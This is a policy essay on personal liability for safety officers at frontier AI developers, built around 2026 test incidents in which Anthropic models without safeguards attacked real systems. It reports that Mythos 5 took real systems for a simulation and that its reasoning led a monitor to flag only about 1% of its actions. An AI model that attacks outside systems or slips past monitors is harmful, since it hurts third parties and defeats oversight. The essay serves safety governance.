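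A competent certifier could reasonably have signed for that version, because the pre-release audit had not revealed misalignment this severe, much as routine tests missed the impurity in valsartan. In this hypothetical case, a regulator should not find the officer at fault, though people who had since read about the attacks might be hard to persuade.

Under a wider law, the officer would also have had to sign before Irregular received a model without its usual safeguards. This signature might have prevented the harm, but only if the officer had insisted that someone check whether the test environment was connected to the internet. An officer who accepted a contractor's word that it wasn't would risk repeating Carlos Abarca's mistake at TSB. The officer would also have little time to ask because, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, these assessments typically take 48 to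 72 hours and involve at least thousands of simulations.

### Who controlled the test

Neither company fully controlled the test. Irregular built the environment, picked the fictional company's name, and missed the real domain in its background check. Anthropic supplied the models without their usual safeguards and wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access. Anthropic says the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, and that it will work with customers on a clearer way to agree on each test's set-up.

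Other companies used Irregular too. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", which resembles aviation's just culture. Personal duties could make people less open, unless the law protected what they told investigators.

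The map design would have helped here if someone had thought to put outside tests on the map. Anthropic had been tightening its internal security since April, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". With no written duty, the head of research could say containment was the contractor's job, and the safety officer could say the tests were meant to measure hacking skill and someone else handled security.

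### What reasonable steps would have been

Anthropic lists measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The two companies could have checked every route to the internet before starting, monitored the logs as the tests ran, and read more of the transcripts afterwards. But the list was written after the incidents, so each measure needs to be assessed separately to decide whether a competent person would have taken it beforehand.

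Checking the connection is the easiest requirement to defend, because it takes little effort and the models had instructions to attack and none of their usual safeguards. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it was largely relying on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. An officer could not safely argue that other companies skipped the check too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

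Reading more transcripts would have helped much less. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked real systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six. For an even chance, they would have needed to read more than 15,000.

Live monitoring is in between. Anthropic already monitored some high-risk tests in real time, so an investigator could ask why it did not monitor these tests. But it did not build a tool specifically to detect and block escapes from test environments until after the incidents. It would be harsh to penalise an officer for lacking a tool the company had not yet built, and more reasonable to ask whether the officer had requested one.

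### Who would be blamed

Under a wide certifier law, an investigator would start with the person who signed for the test. If the law were narrow, there would be no such signature, and the investigator might turn to whoever dealt with the contractor.

The chief executive would have a fair defence. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month to find and repair faults. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A regulator would have to decide whether a competent chief executive would have asked specifically about outside tests. The case against the chief executive would be much stronger if the safety officer had asked for money to check those environments and been refused.

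Under the map design, a regulator could examine the containment failure and the choice of Mythos 5 version separately. The head of research might answer for both, and the safety officer for how he or she interpreted the test results. However, none of the designs would cover the Irregular engineers who chose the name and set up the environment, because the duties apply only inside the frontier developer. Those engineers were closest to the error, so without clear duties further up they could easily take the blame.

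Existing law is uncertain. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that a company might count as reckless under the American hacking law if it disabled a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. No court has tested this theory, and it fits Anthropic poorly because the company did not know about the connection. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks a 1990 Act may not cover the negligent or reckless release of a system that can cause such harm.

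The practical advice from Cohen and colleagues may matter more for a safety officer. They suggest that companies record the risk assessment for every test with reduced safeguards and name the staff who approved it. A company that does this will have named someone without giving that person any of the powers or protections in the three designs.

### Why a model is harder to certify than a medicine

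A QP checks a batch against limits that a regulator has already approved. Frontier developers mostly write their own limits, and the limits are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the definitions often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto.

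Competent assessors can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even a written one. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far Anthropic's models could automate research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low. An officer who had relied on the February report when signing could have been right about the risk without having adequately justified that judgement.

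A certificate at public release would also come too late for dangers that arise before release. A batch of tablets cannot hurt patients while in quarantine, but the Claude models caused harm during the tests meant to assess them. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI risks begin during development, and warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

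A certificate can also go out of date. Tablets change little after they leave the factory, but a developer can update a model, connect it to new tools or supply it to some customers with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the first three incidents, so a certificate for the protected version of a model is weak evidence that an unprotected version is safe.

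Some of the most useful evidence appears only after release. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A certifier who must sign on launch day would not have that evidence.

Test results are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that the model will behave better in tests than in real use. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model instead mistook real systems for part of a simulation and attacked them. An officer therefore cannot assume that a model will behave the same way outside a test. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for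 Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to the real world.

A monitoring system can make the same error. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, so an officer relying on it would have seen little sign of a problem. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

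Finally, personal penalties cannot grow with the size of a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance it can get, but the cap doesn't limit the damage, and one officer could pay far less than the cap.

### Certifying the work behind a release

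One way is to have the officer certify the company's safety work rather than the model's safety. The officer would certify that the company checked the test environment before running the required tests on this version of the model, investigated bad results and listed the doubts that remain. An inspector could check each of these statements.

Anthropic's August rules for outside partners show what such requirements might look like. Before testing a model with reduced safeguards, a partner should confirm that the environment is sealed, let the model try to break out under close supervision, and make sure that the exercise has a solution. The prompt should forbid internet access rather than just say there is none, because that claim may be false. Someone should also monitor each run live. Several of these rules directly address faults in the 2026 tests, so they are much better at preventing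 a repeat than at finding a new kind of failure. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored near zero on looking for unknown risks.

The officer could also sign certificates in stages, first for use by a few hundred people and then for a wider release once the company had examined what happened. A certificate would expire after a fixed time or a major update. Staging the release would give the officer some of the evidence from real use that METR found valuable, but would slow the launch.

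Certifying that a process was followed is useful only if the process is good, so someone other than the company should set the minimum. Public standards could start with what developers already do. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For governance, which includes who decides and who checks, it would score 75%. Irregular is planning a paper on best practice for tests, and Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts may already use voluntary standards to judge whether a company was careful. But a standard written by the industry alone may be weak, and any standard will lag behind new models. The law should therefore judge officers by the standard in force on the day they sign, and require them to report known dangers that the standard does not cover.

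The duty can also cover only honesty and diligence. The officer would be liable for a false statement or a careless assessment, whether or not harm followed, but not for a disaster that careful work had failed to predict. This partly solves the problem of scale, because the penalty no longer depends on a rare event. Suppose an officer believes that a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that after a disaster they would have a 50% chance of losing £5 million. Signing then costs them £25,000 on average. If an inspector has a one-in-five chance of catching careless work, and the fine is £200,000, carelessness costs another £40,000 on average. A careful officer would expect to pay almost none of that £40,000.

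An honesty rule must leave room for honest corrections. Anthropic published its July account a week after it began searching, and said in September that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. If the officer who approved the July account could have been penalized just because it was wrong, the safest course would have been to say nothing until September. The rule should punish people who knew that a statement was misleading or did not care whether it was, and people who did not correct it once they learned it was wrong.

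An outside audit could test the officer's work before anything goes wrong. METR's experience suggests that this is possible, but that the auditor's rights vary greatly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither.

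In November METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions existed. A company has legitimate secrets, so a law might let it keep such evidence from the public but not from the regulator. Anthropic has agreed to an inquiry into the test incidents in which METR can read transcripts from outside that period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

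An audit protects an officer who did careful work, because it creates a record that the company did not write. An officer could also use an audit as an excuse, so an AI law should require the officer's reliance on an auditor to be well founded, as Annex 16 does for QPs.

### How the designs compare

| Criterion | Certifier | Chief executive | Map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leverage for the officer | Strong over anything that needs a signature, weak elsewhere | Depends on how much the chief executive fears a penalty | Moderate, and covers training and tests as well as release |
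| Over-caution | Highest | Lowest | Moderate, with the most paperwork |
| Concealment | Staff or managers may keep bad news from the officer | The chief executive may discourage written warnings | Harder, because three people need an accurate record |
| Recruitment | Hardest for the officer's post | Easiest for the officer's post, but founders may resist | Several exposed posts, each with a narrower duty |

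The certifier has the most leverage because the company cannot override a refusal. But most certifier laws would not have applied at the point when the 2026 incidents happened. The chief executive could have prevented them by paying for better containment, but only if he or she had known that it was inadequate. The map would have done the most to make someone responsible for the contractor's environment, provided its drafters had thought to include that environment. A law could combine the map with a narrow version of the certifier's veto. No test with reduced safeguards could begin until the safety officer had confirmed that the environment was sealed, or had approved any internet access in writing. Whether the environment is sealed is a question of fact, much like the ones a QP answers.

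Over-caution about tests could make a release more dangerous. An officer who fears blame for an escape might refuse every realistic hacking test, and the company would learn less about what the model can do before releasing it. Irregular makes the related point that a test without internet access may no longer resemble a real attack. A certifier who answers for both the test and the release has reason to weigh the two risks against each other, but an officer who answers only for containment does not. Under the map design, the chief executive or the board should therefore be able to approve a risky test over the officer's objection, and should then answer for it.

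Concealment may be the most serious concern. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic found them only because it searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. An officer who faced a penalty for every escape would have had good reason not to search. All three designs should therefore reduce or remove the penalty for an honest mistake that the officer finds and reports, and treat a failure to look as a breach. In the chief executive design, the officer has little to lose by reporting, but the chief executive may prefer to hear bad news in person and leave no record. The map gives the head of research and the safety officer separate reasons to write down what they told each other, though it could also turn ordinary technical disagreements into legal correspondence.

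Few people have done a job like this before. Of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer's in detail. The certifier design would place the heaviest burden on this small group, because one person would make the decision and bear its consequences. In the chief executive design, the officer's post should be easier to fill, but the sanction is harder to apply to the chief executive. A ban can remove a founder from that office, but the founder keeps their shares and, if they still control the board, can choose a successor who will follow their wishes.
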